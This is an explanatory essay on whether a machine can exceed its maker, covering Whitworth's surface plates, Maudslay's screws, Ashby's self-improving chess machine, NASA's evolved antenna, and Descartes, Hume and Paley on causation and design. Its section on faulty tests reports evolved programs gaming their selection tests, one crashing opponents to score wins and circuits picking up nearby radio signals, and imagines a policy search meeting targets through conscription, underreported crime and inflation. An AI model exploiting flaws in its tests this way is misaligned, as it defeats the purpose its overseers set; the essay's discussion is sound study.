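Whitworth's presses could exert up to 8,000 tons because a hydraulic press works like a lever. A pump's small piston pushes water into a large cylinder, where the same pressure acts on a much bigger piston, called the ram. If the ram has a thousand times the area of the pump's piston, it exerts a thousand times the force and moves a thousandth of the distance.

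The English inventor Joseph Bramah, who patented a hydraulic press in 1795, had difficulty stopping water from leaking around the ram. He first packed the gap so tightly that the ram would not go back down. The solution, described in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age* (Cantrell and Cookson, 2002), was a leather collar with a U-shaped cross-section. Water enters the U and spreads its edges against the ram, so higher pressure makes a tighter seal, and the collar relaxes when the pressure drops. Bramah's foreman, Henry Maudslay, claimed the idea was his, although some historians doubt this. Leather is far weaker than iron, but it can seal the press because the water provides the force that holds it in place.

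Makers of synthetic diamond use a press to produce a material much harder than the press. They usually start with graphite, whose carbon atoms form flat sheets that attract each other only weakly. Diamond is about 50% denser than graphite, so high pressure favours diamond. But the atoms in graphite must first break their existing bonds, so squeezing a crystal does not simply collapse it into diamond.

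In December 1954, researchers at General Electric made diamond by a method that manufacturers still use in modified forms. The Swedish company ASEA had made some the year before but kept it secret. Manufacturers place graphite and a metal such as iron or nickel in a small chamber, then bring them to roughly 5 GPa (50,000 atmospheres) and 1,500 °C. The metal melts and dissolves carbon from the graphite, and at that pressure the dissolved carbon crystallizes as diamond. The diamond remains when the pressure and temperature fall, because turning back into graphite would require breaking strong bonds.

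The parts of the press that squeeze the chamber are usually tungsten carbide, which has a hardness of about 15 GPa, compared with about 100 GPa for diamond. They can be softer than the diamond they make because they only have to withstand the 5 GPa needed to form it, and steel rings around them help. Pressing on one square centimetre at 5 GPa takes a force equal to the weight of about 51 tonnes, which a hydraulic press can easily supply. Manufacturers can also make diamond without high pressure by passing an electrical discharge or microwaves through methane and hydrogen, so that carbon from the methane settles on a diamond seed layer by layer. Some graphite may form too, but the hydrogen removes it faster than it removes diamond.

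Cutters can shape diamond without using anything harder. They have polished it with diamond powder since the late Middle Ages. Diamond is much harder to wear away in some directions than in others, and the grains in a powder point in all directions, so some of them always present a harder direction than the surface being polished. Making the first batch of powder doesn't require a diamond tool, because diamond is brittle enough to crush in a steel mortar. Cutters can also split a stone along planes that fewer bonds cross, or use a laser to burn a narrow slot through it.

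### Accuracy

Machine tools pass on their own errors to what they make, and each copy can add more. Whitworth pointed out in an 1840 paper that lathes and planing machines help make all other machines and continually reproduce surfaces like their own. If workshops could only copy, none could be more accurate than its best reference, and accuracy would tend to decline over time.

Engineers can make surfaces flatter than a planing machine can by comparing imperfect surfaces with each other. Whitworth began with two metal plates, planed as flat as the machine could make them. He coated one with colouring matter and rubbed the other against it. The colour appeared in patches that marked the high spots, whereas it would have spread evenly if both surfaces had been true. He scraped off the high spots by hand and repeated the test until the plates matched. Earlier mechanics had finished such surfaces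 by grinding, which he said never made them true.

Two plates can match without being flat, because a dome fits a hollow of the same curvature. Whitworth therefore added a third plate and adjusted all three until every pair matched.

The reason this works takes only a little algebra. Let a be the height of plate A's surface above or below a perfectly flat plane at some point, with hollows counted as negative, and let b and c be the heights at the matching points on plates B and C. Two plates fit at that point when a bump on one meets an equal hollow on the other. If all three pairs fit, then

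- a + b = 0
- b + c = 0
- a + c = 0

Adding the first and third equations and subtracting the second gives 2a = 0. So a is zero, and b and c must be zero as well.

Suppose A has a dome two thousandths of an inch high, and the workman scrapes B to fit A and then C to fit B. B now has a hollow of two thousandths, and C has a dome like A's. When he puts A and C together, they touch in the middle and leave a gap of four thousandths at the edges. If he takes two thousandths off each dome, both plates become flat. If he misjudges and takes three off A and one off C, they still fit each other, but each has an error of one thousandth, half the original. He then refits B to A, compares B with C, and continues.

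*Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, an old turning manual on Chest of Books, applies the method to straight-edges, starting with three pieces of mahogany made as straight as a joiner's plane allows. For metal plates, it advises the workman to switch from a file to a scraper. To help him see the small patches of colour, it recommends a paper screen to cut the glare from the metal, with a candle behind the screen at night.

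The algebra above assumes that the plates' orientation doesn't matter, but a workman has to turn one plate over to place it on another, which swaps its left and right sides. This makes no difference to a central dome, but it lets one kind of error, a twist, go undetected. Ash demonstrates this in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* with three sheets of paper. Each sheet's top-left and bottom-right corners are marked "high" and the other two "low". When one sheet is turned over onto another like the page of a book, every high corner meets a low one. All three sheets have the same shape, so every pair fits, although none is flat.

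The workman can detect the twist by giving one plate a quarter turn before comparing the plates, so that high corners meet high corners and low corners meet low ones. If each corner is one thousandth of an inch too high or too low, the plates touch at two opposite corners and stand four thousandths apart at the other two.

The height of the twisted surface is kxy, where x and y are distances across and up from the centre of the plate and k sets the size of the twist. Turning a plate over changes x to −x, so its height becomes −kxy, which cancels the lower plate's kxy. A quarter turn of the lower plate changes its height to −kxy as well. The two heights then add up to −2kxy, which is zero everywhere only if k is zero.

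Plates can pass both the original comparisons and the quarter-turn test without being flat. Ash believes they cannot, but he did not write down his proof. Three plates with the shape xy(x² − y²), which has four high areas alternating with four low ones around the centre, pass all these tests. Sliding the plates over each other exposes this shape. If the errors are shallow, surfaces that still fit after sliding in every direction must have the form px² + qxy + ry², apart from a slight tilt. Passing the three-way comparison requires p and r to be zero, and passing the quarter-turn test requires q to be zero.

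*The testing of plane surfaces*, a Royal Society paper of 1912, went further and stated that making three plates together is the only way to originate a true plane. That is too strong, because a still liquid is also nearly flat. Away from the edges of its container, its surface follows the curve of the Earth, which departs from flat by only about 20 millionths of a millimetre over one metre. But a workman cannot find a plate's high spots by rubbing it against a liquid.

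### Maudslay and Whitworth

Whitworth, who often gets the credit for the three-plate method, probably learned at least part of it from Maudslay, for whom he went to work in London in 1825. James Nasmyth, who joined Maudslay in 1829, says in his memoir, available on Bibliomania, that Maudslay's men made their standard plates three at a time, rubbing them together and scraping off the last high points. He calls the method a very old workshop "dodge".

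Nasmyth was writing more than forty years after Whitworth's 1840 paper, and the two men may have disliked each other. Cantrell and Cookson conclude that Maudslay's plates were imperfect and that Whitworth soon surpassed them, perhaps after Maudslay set him the problem. According to the obituary, Whitworth told a workmate named John Hampson that if two plates were true, one ought to lift the other. Hampson replied that Whitworth knew nothing about it, but Whitworth kept working in his lodgings until he could show Hampson three finished plates.

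Maudslay faced the same kind of problem with screws, since he needed an accurate screw to guide the machine that cut accurate screws. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916), an extract from Roe's book, describes his solution. He set a hardened, crescent-shaped knife at a precise angle against a rotating cylinder of wood, tin or brass. The slanting blade drove the cylinder steadily along as it turned, while a second tool cut the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way and used the best of them to guide a lathe. The guide screw could be softer than the metal being cut because a separate steel tool did the cutting.

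One of his later screws was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch, and its nut gripped 600 threads at once. A long nut evens out small errors in the thread. If the errors in the 600 turns were independent, their average would typically be about a twenty-fourth (1/√600) of the error in a single turn. But an error that grew steadily along the screw would not average out.

Screws also let people measure lengths much smaller than the hand can control. Maudslay's bench micrometer, which he called the Lord Chancellor because it settled every dispute, had a screw with 100 threads to the inch and a dial with 100 divisions, so turning the dial by one division moved the jaw a ten-thousandth of an inch. Whitworth's machine achieved the same movement per division with 20 threads to the inch and a wheel with 500 divisions. If the rim of such a wheel measured 50 inches around, a hand moving it by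 a tenth of an inch would move the jaw a thousandth as far. This ratio, which in a lever would multiply force, here reduces the errors of an unsteady hand.

Whitworth also relied on touch, which can detect small differences better than the eye. Before his time, according to the obituary, a good workman did well to make a shaft accurate to a thirty-second of an inch (about 0.8 mm). A child can feel which of two cylinders fits a hole more loosely when they differ by a five-thousandth of an inch. Whitworth's men checked their work with gauges that differed by a thousandth or a ten-thousandth. For finer measurements, his machine held a steel bar so lightly between two flat surfaces that widening the gap by one division on the wheel let the bar drop.

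A dial can have finer divisions than the machine can reliably measure, so claims about these machines' accuracy need some care. According to Science Museum Group's *Whitworth Measuring Machine*, Maudslay's micrometer was accurate to six thousandths of an inch, sixty times coarser than one division on its dial. That figure is hard to reconcile with a 1918 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which found small errors from springiness in the instrument but called its accuracy extraordinary for its age. Maudslay's production lathe of about 1800 could work to several thousandths of an inch, according to The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800*.

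Whitworth claimed to detect differences of a millionth of an inch, but Science Museum Group's *Micrometer type mechanical comparator* reports that the National Physical Laboratory has shown this to be untrue. For everyday use, his workshop had a different machine, accurate to a forty-thousandth of an inch (Science Museum Group, *Whitworth's workshop length measuring machine for measuring to an accuracy of 1/40,000*).

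Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020) says Maudslay's flat surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter, which would be a hundred-thousandth of an inch, or 0.25 micrometres. A present-day inspection plate may be accurate to 50 millionths of an inch, about 1.3 micrometres, according to the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop. Whitworth's ordinary plates are unlikely to have been five times better. The figure is more plausible for a small plate, such as the pair in Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, because a small area is easier to make flat. But Linda Hall Library also repeats the claim about a millionth of an inch, which makes its figure for flatness less trustworthy.

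### Limits on power, strength and accuracy

A power amplifier depends on its energy supply. The stoker's ratio of 255,000 is no use once the coal runs out, and coal is worth digging for power only if it yields more work than it takes to obtain. The engine's temperatures also limit its efficiency. The most efficient possible engine turns a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures at which it takes in and gives off heat, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 180 °C (453 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), that fraction is 31 per cent. Better workmanship can bring an engine closer to this limit but not beyond it.

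For materials, the limit is the strength of the bonds. A cable of uniform thickness that hangs from one end breaks under its own weight at a length of

L = σ/(ρg),

where σ is the greatest stress it can bear, ρ its density and g the strength of gravity. For strong steel wire, which can bear about 2 GPa, L is about 26 km. Calculations put the strength of a flawless diamond at roughly 90 GPa in its weakest direction, which would allow about 2,600 km if gravity stayed constant along the cable. No diamond cable exists, and a real one would have flaws. Better manufacturing could remove the flaws, but going much beyond the strength of a perfect crystal would require stronger bonds.

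With the three-plate method, the limit is how small a misfit the comparison can reveal. Suppose a workman cannot detect a misfit smaller than e. When all three pairs seem to fit, each of the sums a + b, b + c and a + c may still lie anywhere between −e and +e. Since

2a = (a + b) + (a + c) − (b + c),

The size of 2a cannot exceed 3e, so the size of a cannot exceed 1.5e. The plates' initial roughness doesn't affect this limit, although rougher plates take longer to scrape.

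Temperature makes very small differences hard to measure. A one-inch steel bar grows by about a millionth of an inch when it warms by a tenth of a degree Celsius, so handling one of two bars is enough to spoil a comparison as fine as the one Whitworth claimed. Garzón, Galvis and colleagues report that the usual methods of calibrating flat surfaces still have uncertainties of the order of micrometres.

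Opticians can measure flatness more precisely with light. When they rest one polished glass surface on another, the reflections form dark bands. The gap between the surfaces changes by half a wavelength from one band to the next, which is about 0.3 micrometres for red light. A slight bend in a band shows an error of a small fraction of that. With finer comparisons, makers can produce flatter surfaces, until the remaining errors approach the size of single atoms.

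## How a designer can get better choices than his own

Whitworth's workmen could make a plate flatter than any they started with because rubbing two plates together showed them where to scrape. W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist who wrote about the stoker, thought a designer could similarly get good decisions from a machine. If the machine can learn which of its decisions turn out well, the designer doesn't have to know the right ones beforehand.

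Ashby, a psychiatrist, worked this idea out for chess. According to Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, Ashby discussed it in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences on cybernetics and published an article that year called "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?"

### Winning by judgment

Ashby chose the word "outplay" to exclude wins that come just from calculating further ahead, which is enough to beat a mediocre player. He stipulated that if the designer can see only three moves ahead, the machine may look only three moves ahead as well. Most positions are still undecided after three moves, so the player has to judge which is most promising. Ashby asked whether the machine could come to judge better than its designer could have taught it to.

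Strong human players also depend on judgment of this kind. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener points out that nobody can work through every reply and counter-reply, even in checkers. He adds that doing so might not be the best policy anyway against an opponent with the same limits. Expert players use incomplete strategic evaluations instead, and Wiener says game-playing machines work in much the same way.

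A simple evaluation gives each position a score:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures a feature of the position, such as how many knights a player has left or how many squares his pieces can reach. Each w is the weight given to that feature. A designer who sets the weights from his own experience gets a machine that misjudges the same positions he does.

Ashby proposed to take the rules of judgment from a random source, which would produce some that the designer would never have thought of, and to let wins and losses decide which ones the machine keeps. Applied to the formula above, the procedure would be:

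1. The random source changes a few weights or adds a new feature.
2. The machine plays a series of games with the changed formula.
3. If its results improve, it keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old formula.
4. It repeats these steps with another random change.

Suppose the designer wrongly believes that a knight is worth more than a rook. Sooner or later a random change will reverse the two weights, the machine will win more games, and the new weights will be kept. The designer only has to know the rules well enough to build a machine that can tell a win from a loss. He doesn't need to notice his mistake or understand why the machine has improved.

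The procedure is slow because luck affects the results. Suppose a change raises the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, ignoring draws. Over n games, the share of wins typically varies by about 0.5/√n through chance. For the improvement to be at least twice this variation, 0.5/√n must be no more than 0.025, so n must be at least 400. At ten minutes a game, the machine would need about 67 hours to test one change with reasonable confidence.

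### The objections at the Macy conference

Two engineers at the conference doubted that the random source did anything useful. Julian Bigelow, who had helped build John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, objected that randomness adds no information. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that a systematic search would work just as well.

Both men were right about the random source. Nothing connects the noise in a vacuum tube with chess, so the noise can't favour good rules over bad ones. A systematic search can even be faster. If only one of 1,000 rules is good, a machine that tries them in a fixed order will find it after about 500 trials on average, while one that picks rules at random, and may repeat them, will need about 1,000.

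Random drawing has some practical advantages. The machine needs no record of what it has already tried, and its search doesn't depend on an order the designer chose. If he listed the rules from most to least plausible but judges plausibility poorly, a systematic search will begin with the bad ones.

However, neither objection counts against the use of wins and losses. Ashby could replace the random source with Wiesner's systematic search, and the machine could still end up with better rules than its designer's. If he removed the results of the games, the machine would have no basis for keeping one rule over another. So the information about chess comes from the results, and the random source supplies only variety. A single result gives little information, about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) if a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options.

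Ashby later accepted a general limit of this kind. In his 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?*, he wrote that both people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* applies the same idea to the chess machine and concludes that its true designer is its builder combined with the environment that sends it information.

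Much of what the environment contributes is the fact that some ways of playing win more often than others. A critic could call the environment a second designer that the machine hasn't outplayed, but this fact has no level of skill that could cap the machine's. The opponents' levels of skill can matter, because once the machine wins every game against a weak opponent, it can't learn from further games against him which of two good rules is better. But the machine only has to win most of its games against its designer to outplay him, so it doesn't need to practice against anyone stronger than he is.

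### Selection amplifiers

In his 1956 essay on amplifying intelligence, Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general. He treated a solution as a selection from a set of possibilities and measured the selection in bits. Picking one of N equally likely items is a selection of log₂ N bits.

Producing the possibilities is the easy part. Ashby's example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so 73 left-or-right choices are enough to specify the equation. He treated the turns of colliding air molecules as such choices and calculated that the sequence for the equation occurs more than 100,000 times a second in every cubic centimetre of air.

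The figure is about right. A cubic centimetre of air contains roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁹ molecules, and each collides around 7 × 10⁹ times a second:

- Collisions per second: about 1.9 × 10²⁹
- Strings of 73 turns per second: about 2.6 × 10²⁷
- Correct strings per second: 2.6 × 10²⁷ ÷ 2⁷³ ≈ 270,000

Nobody can learn trigonometry by reading the random motion of air molecules as text, because nothing separates the correct strings from the far more numerous wrong ones. Ashby thought that people admire geniuses for the wrong reason, since new ideas are easy to produce and a genius is remarkable for how well he discards the bad ones.

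He then answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. His answer used the same two stages as the stoker example. The designer makes a small selection, which starts a process that makes a larger one. For example, a gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil.

In Ashby's numerical example, he wants to phone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection, but it leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Ashby used the term "selection amplifier" for a device that does this, selecting from a wider range than its designer did in building it.

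The example proves less than it seems to, because the secretary chose from a wider range without choosing a better plumber. If Green is incompetent, her 15.6 bits of selection don't help. She also couldn't have found the number from a one-bit message alone, since she needed a name Ashby already knew and a directory the telephone company had compiled.

An IQ score ranks a person against other people and isn't an amount that a machine could multiply, so Ashby was wrong to write that an intelligence amplifier as powerful as a workman's engine would give its user an IQ of a million. A selection amplifier improves on its designer's choices only if its second stage includes a test that picks better options than he would have.

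Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, did have such a test. It had four electrical boxes that acted on one another, each with a needle that could swing. Ashby wanted settings that would keep all four needles steady at the centre, but he didn't work out what those settings were. He supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, and whenever the needles failed to settle, the machine switched combinations until they did. If only one combination had worked, finding it would have been an 18-bit selection, but many did.

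The Homeostat stopped at the first combination that passed, so the setting it found was acceptable but not necessarily the best. Ashby expected critics to say that all the variety still came from him, since he had supplied the table. He answered that a designer could use a noisy vacuum tube instead. By Bigelow's reasoning, this change makes little difference, because the machine got its information about which settings would work from the needles, not from the table or the tube.

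### Recorded moves and searches for winning moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, made a similar argument in *Building Something Smarter*, a blog post of 2 November 2008. He considered a programmer who tries to build a chess machine by recording a good move for every position. Chess has far too many positions for this to work, probably more than 10⁴⁰. Yudkowsky argued that even if the programmer could record a move for each one, the machine would play no better than he does, because he would have chosen every move. To get a better player, the programmer has to write a program that searches for winning moves.

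A program that replays recorded moves would probably beat its author in an ordinary game, because it never gets tired or runs short of time. It could also combine the best moves of several authors, but it could never play a move that none of them had thought of.

A search can find such moves because a good answer is often easier to recognise than to produce. Most beginners can confirm a checkmate that they would never have found. Anyone who can multiply can quickly check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but may need a while to find the two factors when given only 8,051.

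A programmer who relies on search can no longer predict the machine's exact moves. If he could, he could play as well himself. He can still predict that the moves will tend to win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend who knows the city. The passenger can't predict which turns the friend will take but has good reason to expect to reach the airport.

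Yudkowsky's main example was the chess computer Deep Blue. It relied heavily on calculating many moves ahead, so Ashby's three-move rule would have excluded it, and its success doesn't answer Ashby's narrower question about judgment.

Yudkowsky also argued that testing usually plays a small part in human engineering. An engineer who tests four promising designs and keeps the best gets at most two bits of selection from the tests, so the rest of the selection must come from the thinking that produced the four designs. This is true of that one project, but much of what the engineer knows comes from other people's earlier tests. Besides ranking designs, an engineer can also use tests to find out whether his best attempt is good enough to trust or needs more work, as a reader pointed out in *Seq Rerun Building Something Smarter*, a later discussion of the post.

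### The cost of search

The number of possibilities can make a search hopeless. Ashby imagined a problem with 1,000 components, each of which can take 100 values. A solver that can test only complete combinations might need as many as 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, tests. If it can test each component separately, it needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

A combination lock shows the same difference on a small scale. A thief may have to try all 1,000 settings of a lock with three ten-digit wheels. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, he needs at most 30 trials.

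Ashby also gave a lower bound. If every test could rule out half of the remaining possibilities, the solver would need only about 6,644 tests (log₂(100¹⁰⁰⁰)).

| Method | Tests needed, at most | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| Test every combination | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years |
| Test each component separately | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Rule out half each time | about 6,644 | 1 hour 51 minutes |

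A faster machine makes almost no difference to the first row. At a million tests every microsecond, the search would still take 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years.

The same number of tests can therefore produce very different amounts of selection. A solver that draws 100,000 complete combinations at random and keeps the best will typically get one in the top hundred-thousandth, a selection of about 17 bits. If it can instead test one component at a time, with 100 tests for each of 1,000 components, it gets about 6.6 bits per component, or 6,644 in all.

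Ashby's other example, a chess calculation, contains a mistake. He assumed that each side has ten men, that each man can move to about six squares, and that the machine must consider two moves by White and two by Black. At a million possibilities a second, he estimated, this would take nearly a billion billion years. But he counted as if all ten men moved at every turn, which gives 6¹⁰ options per turn and 6⁴⁰ over four turns. A chess player moves only one man per turn, so he has about 60 options, and four turns give 60⁴, or about 13 million, which the machine could check in 13 seconds. His general point still holds, because each further turn multiplies the count by 60.

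He expected real problems to be much easier than the worst case, because most have some structure that a solver can use. Searching in a model can also save time. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams located Neptune in a few months by calculating on paper, whereas a telescope search might have taken a lifetime.

Connections between components also reduce the possibilities. Four chair legs that could move independently would have 24 degrees of freedom, but as parts of one chair they have only six. Continuity helps too. When small changes in a design have small effects on how well it works, a designer can improve it step by step, as with an aircraft wing. Chess has little continuity, because moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. This is why Ashby now thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

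Knowing where the solutions lie also helps. In one of his examples, 40 of 144 squares are acceptable. If they are scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials to find one. If he knows that they form a checkered pattern in certain parts of the board, he needs about 2.4.

No search method has an advantage when a problem has no structure to use. In *Adams' Puddle*, the blogger drjo quotes a result by David Wolpert and William Macready, who showed that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. That average weights every problem equally, including the enormous number in which the quality of one option is unrelated to the quality of any other. A method can still work well on antennas or chess, but the designer has to pick one that suits the problem or be lucky.

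### An evolved antenna

Engineers at NASA have used this kind of selection to design hardware that flew in space. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden needed a radio antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three miniature satellites. The antenna had to fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm wide and 15 cm high, weigh at most 165 grams, and work at two frequencies, one for sending and one for receiving.

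The engineers wrote a program to design the antenna instead of drawing it themselves. The program began with random instructions for bending a wire, and a simulator calculated how each resulting antenna would send and receive. The program kept the better designs, combined or slightly changed their instructions, and tested the results. The design it selected looked like a bent paper clip. In 2004 NASA said that the software, running on 80 personal computers, had examined millions of designs.

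The engineers then built the antenna and compared it with a contractor's conventional design, in which four wires wind around a common axis. Each satellite needed two antennas, so the engineers tested pairs on a model of the satellite in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes. A pair of conventional antennas was 38 per cent efficient, a mixed pair was 80 per cent efficient, and a pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient. The evolved design took about three person-months to develop and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

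These figures compare the program with one contractor's work, so they don't rule out that an engineer could have designed a better antenna than the program did. The program also depended on human work. The simulator used laws of electromagnetism that physicists had worked out in the nineteenth century, and the engineers had decided what counted as good performance. But the engineers had not chosen the bends in the wire, and they didn't need to know why those bends worked.

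The project met the main conditions of Ashby's method. Simulations took little enough computing time to run millions of trials, and they were accurate enough that designs which scored well also worked when the engineers built them. The random changes produced shapes that an engineer would be unlikely to draw. A small change to a bend usually has a limited effect on the antenna, so the program could build on partial successes.

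The engineers had added some structure themselves. The program designed only one arm of the antenna, and the finished antenna had four identical copies of it, each turned 90 degrees from the next. This made the search much smaller. If there were 10¹² possible arms, an antenna with four independent arms would have 10⁴⁸ possible designs instead of 10¹².

But this shortcut became a problem when NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit. The antennas now also had to work straight above the satellite, and an antenna with four identical arms sends no signal in that direction, whatever the shape of the arms, so the program could not have found a solution among such antennas. The engineers had to see this themselves and change the program to look for antennas with a single arm. They had a new prototype within about a month, and the satellites carried single-arm antennas into orbit in March 2006.

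### When the test is wrong

A machine that selects by a faulty test will collect the options that exploit the fault. Even a small error rate can spoil a search when good options are rare. Suppose that one rule in 10,000 would improve a chess machine, and that its test passes every good rule but also 1 per cent of the bad ones. Out of a million rules:

- 100 are good, and all of them pass
- 999,900 are bad, and about 9,999 of them pass

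Only about one in 101 of the rules that pass is good. Finding a good rule takes about 13 bits of selection, and this test provides fewer than seven. A second test with the same error rate would leave about as many good rules as bad, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. If both tests made the same mistakes, the second would remove none of the remaining bad rules.

Counting wins can also be a faulty test. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues give an example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of stories from researchers who evolve programs. Students in a university class had written programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program evolved to place a piece very far from the others. Its opponents ran out of memory when representing a board large enough to include that piece, and crashed, which counted as a loss.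 The program therefore scored as an excellent player without having learned anything about getting five in a row.

Physical tests can fail in the same way. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve a circuit that produced a regular oscillating signal. Some of the circuits that passed the test were radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, so they would have been useless in a room without the computers.

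A common remedy is to check a fast test against a slower, more reliable one. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes many systems as having these two levels. For example, a company's managers can judge success by quick measures that may be misguided, but bankruptcy eventually removes companies whose measures are too far wrong. The antenna engineers also used both levels when they selected designs with the simulator and then measured real antennas. The slower test can only correct errors it can detect, and it is often too expensive to use more than a few times.

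Both difficulties are worse for the social and economic problems that Ashby most wanted to solve. He suggested asking a machine for a form of organisation that would stay stable with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A government could meet the first condition by conscripting the unemployed, the second by telling the police to record fewer crimes, and the third by printing money until £500 bought very little. A machine that searched widely enough would probably find such solutions, and testing one on a real country could take years.

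## Whether an effect can be greater than its cause

The antenna's wire had bends that none of its engineers had thought of. An old philosophical principle holds that a cause cannot give its effect anything the cause lacks, which seems to rule this out. Many arguments for the ceiling claim rely on some form of this principle, usually without stating it.

### Descartes's principle

René Descartes stated the principle in the third of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). In the translation on SparkNotes, he says reason makes it plain that a thing's "efficient and total cause" must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. The efficient cause is whatever brings the effect into existence. To support the principle, he asks where the effect could get its reality if not from its cause, and how the cause could supply that reality without having it.

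Reality in this sense comes in degrees, and Descartes distinguished three main levels. A mode, such as a shape or a motion, is a property and has the least reality because it cannot exist on its own. A finite substance, such as a stone or a mind, has more, and God, an infinite substance, has the most. Descartes used this ranking to argue that God exists. His idea of God represented an infinite substance, so he thought only an infinite substance could have caused it.

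A cause can contain what it gives either "formally" or "eminently". *Lecture Supplement on Descartes* explains the difference with the scholar Jean-Marie Beyssade's example of who can give a beggar three coins. A poor man with three coins in his purse has them formally, because he has the very thing he gives. A rich banker has them eminently, because he can supply them from the far greater sum in his account.

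None of this limits how strong a built thing can be. An engineer and a crane are both finite substances, so they have the same degree of reality, and the crane's strength is only a mode. Descartes even thought that his mind, which has no shape and does not move, might be the source of his ideas of shape and motion. He said that since these are only modes and he was a substance, he might contain them eminently.

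Anyone who wants to derive the ceiling claim from Descartes's principle needs two more premises:

1. Whatever has more of the capacity in question has more reality.
2. The maker is the product's total cause.

The first premise would rank finite substances by how much they can lift or how well they play chess, but Descartes's levels of reality don't rank them that way. The second premise is false of the stoker's factory, because the factory's total cause includes the coal. Without the second premise, it follows at most that the maker and everything else that contributed together have as much reality as the product.

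Descartes came closest to the ceiling claim when he discussed the design of machines. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), he imagines someone who has the idea of a very intricate machine, perhaps from seeing one, studying mechanics or being clever enough to invent it. He says that whatever caused the idea must contain all of its intricacy, formally or eminently. The evolved antenna is a difficult case for him because the engineers did not have its shape in mind. He could answer that the total cause also included the program, the simulator and the laws of electromagnetism, but then his principle would not limit the engineers themselves.

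Marin Mersenne collected a set of objections that appeared with Descartes's *Meditations*. One of them challenged the principle that an effect cannot be greater than its cause, on the grounds that sun, rain and earth produce flies and plants, although none of the three is alive. Descartes replied that animals without reason have no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if they did have one, sun, rain and earth could not be their total cause. Both sides had the biology wrong, since flies come from other flies. But the second half of the reply would protect the principle from any counterexample, because whenever an effect seems to exceed its cause, one can say that the cause must have included something more.

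According to *Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite* (2020), philosophers usually reject Descartes's proof of God because they doubt its premises, though they accept that the conclusion follows from them. One common complaint is that nobody understands what the kinds of reality the proof refers to are.

### Hume's reply

David Hume denied that reason alone can establish what causes what. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argues that if we could perceive the power in a cause, we could foresee its effect without any experience. But we can never tell from an object's first appearance what it will produce. For example, he says nobody could work out by pure reasoning that gunpowder explodes.

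On this view, people can learn only from experience whether a cause must already have what it gives its effect. Experience supports the idea for some quantities. James Joule's measurements in the 1840s, for example, helped show that energy is conserved. For many other properties, experience contradicts it. Rubbing two cold sticks together makes them hot. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a fire, but together they form water, which puts fires out.

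A follower of Descartes could answer that failing to see a necessary connection doesn't prove that there isn't one. Hume's argument also leaves open the possibility that people will never build anything that exceeds them in some particular capacity. But anyone who claims they never will needs evidence about that capacity, since a general principle about causes won't settle it.

### The argument from design

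Theologians applied a similar principle to living things. In *Natural Theology* (1802), William Paley argued that someone who finds a watch on a heath will infer that it had a maker, because its parts work together for a purpose. The parts of an eye do too, so Paley concluded that eyes also had a maker. According to *Teleonomy*, he suggested that an intelligent creator was necessary because no other cause was sufficient. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* traces the argument from design to the content version of the ceiling claim, the supposedly self-evident truth that a machine can't show more design than its designer put into it.

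Paley considered the possibility that the watch had come from an earlier one. He imagined a watch containing machinery for making others like it, and said this would only increase the finder's admiration for the original designer. If every watch is an exact copy of the one before, he was right that copying doesn't explain where the design came from.

Hume had described a different way for a design to arise in *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His character Philo imagines admiring a fine ship and taking its carpenter for a genius. The carpenter turns out to be "a stupid mechanic" who copied a craft that others had improved over many generations of trials and mistakes. The ship is therefore better than its builder, or perhaps any one person, could have designed alone.

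In 1859 Charles Darwin showed in *On the Origin of Species* how trial and error could improve living things without a carpenter. Natural selection works as follows:

1. Organisms of the same kind differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences.
2. Some of these differences affect how many offspring survive.
3. The helpful differences become more common in later generations.
4. New differences arise in their descendants, and the process repeats.

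Nobody has to foresee the result at any step. Paley's self-copying watch could not improve in this way because its copies did not vary.

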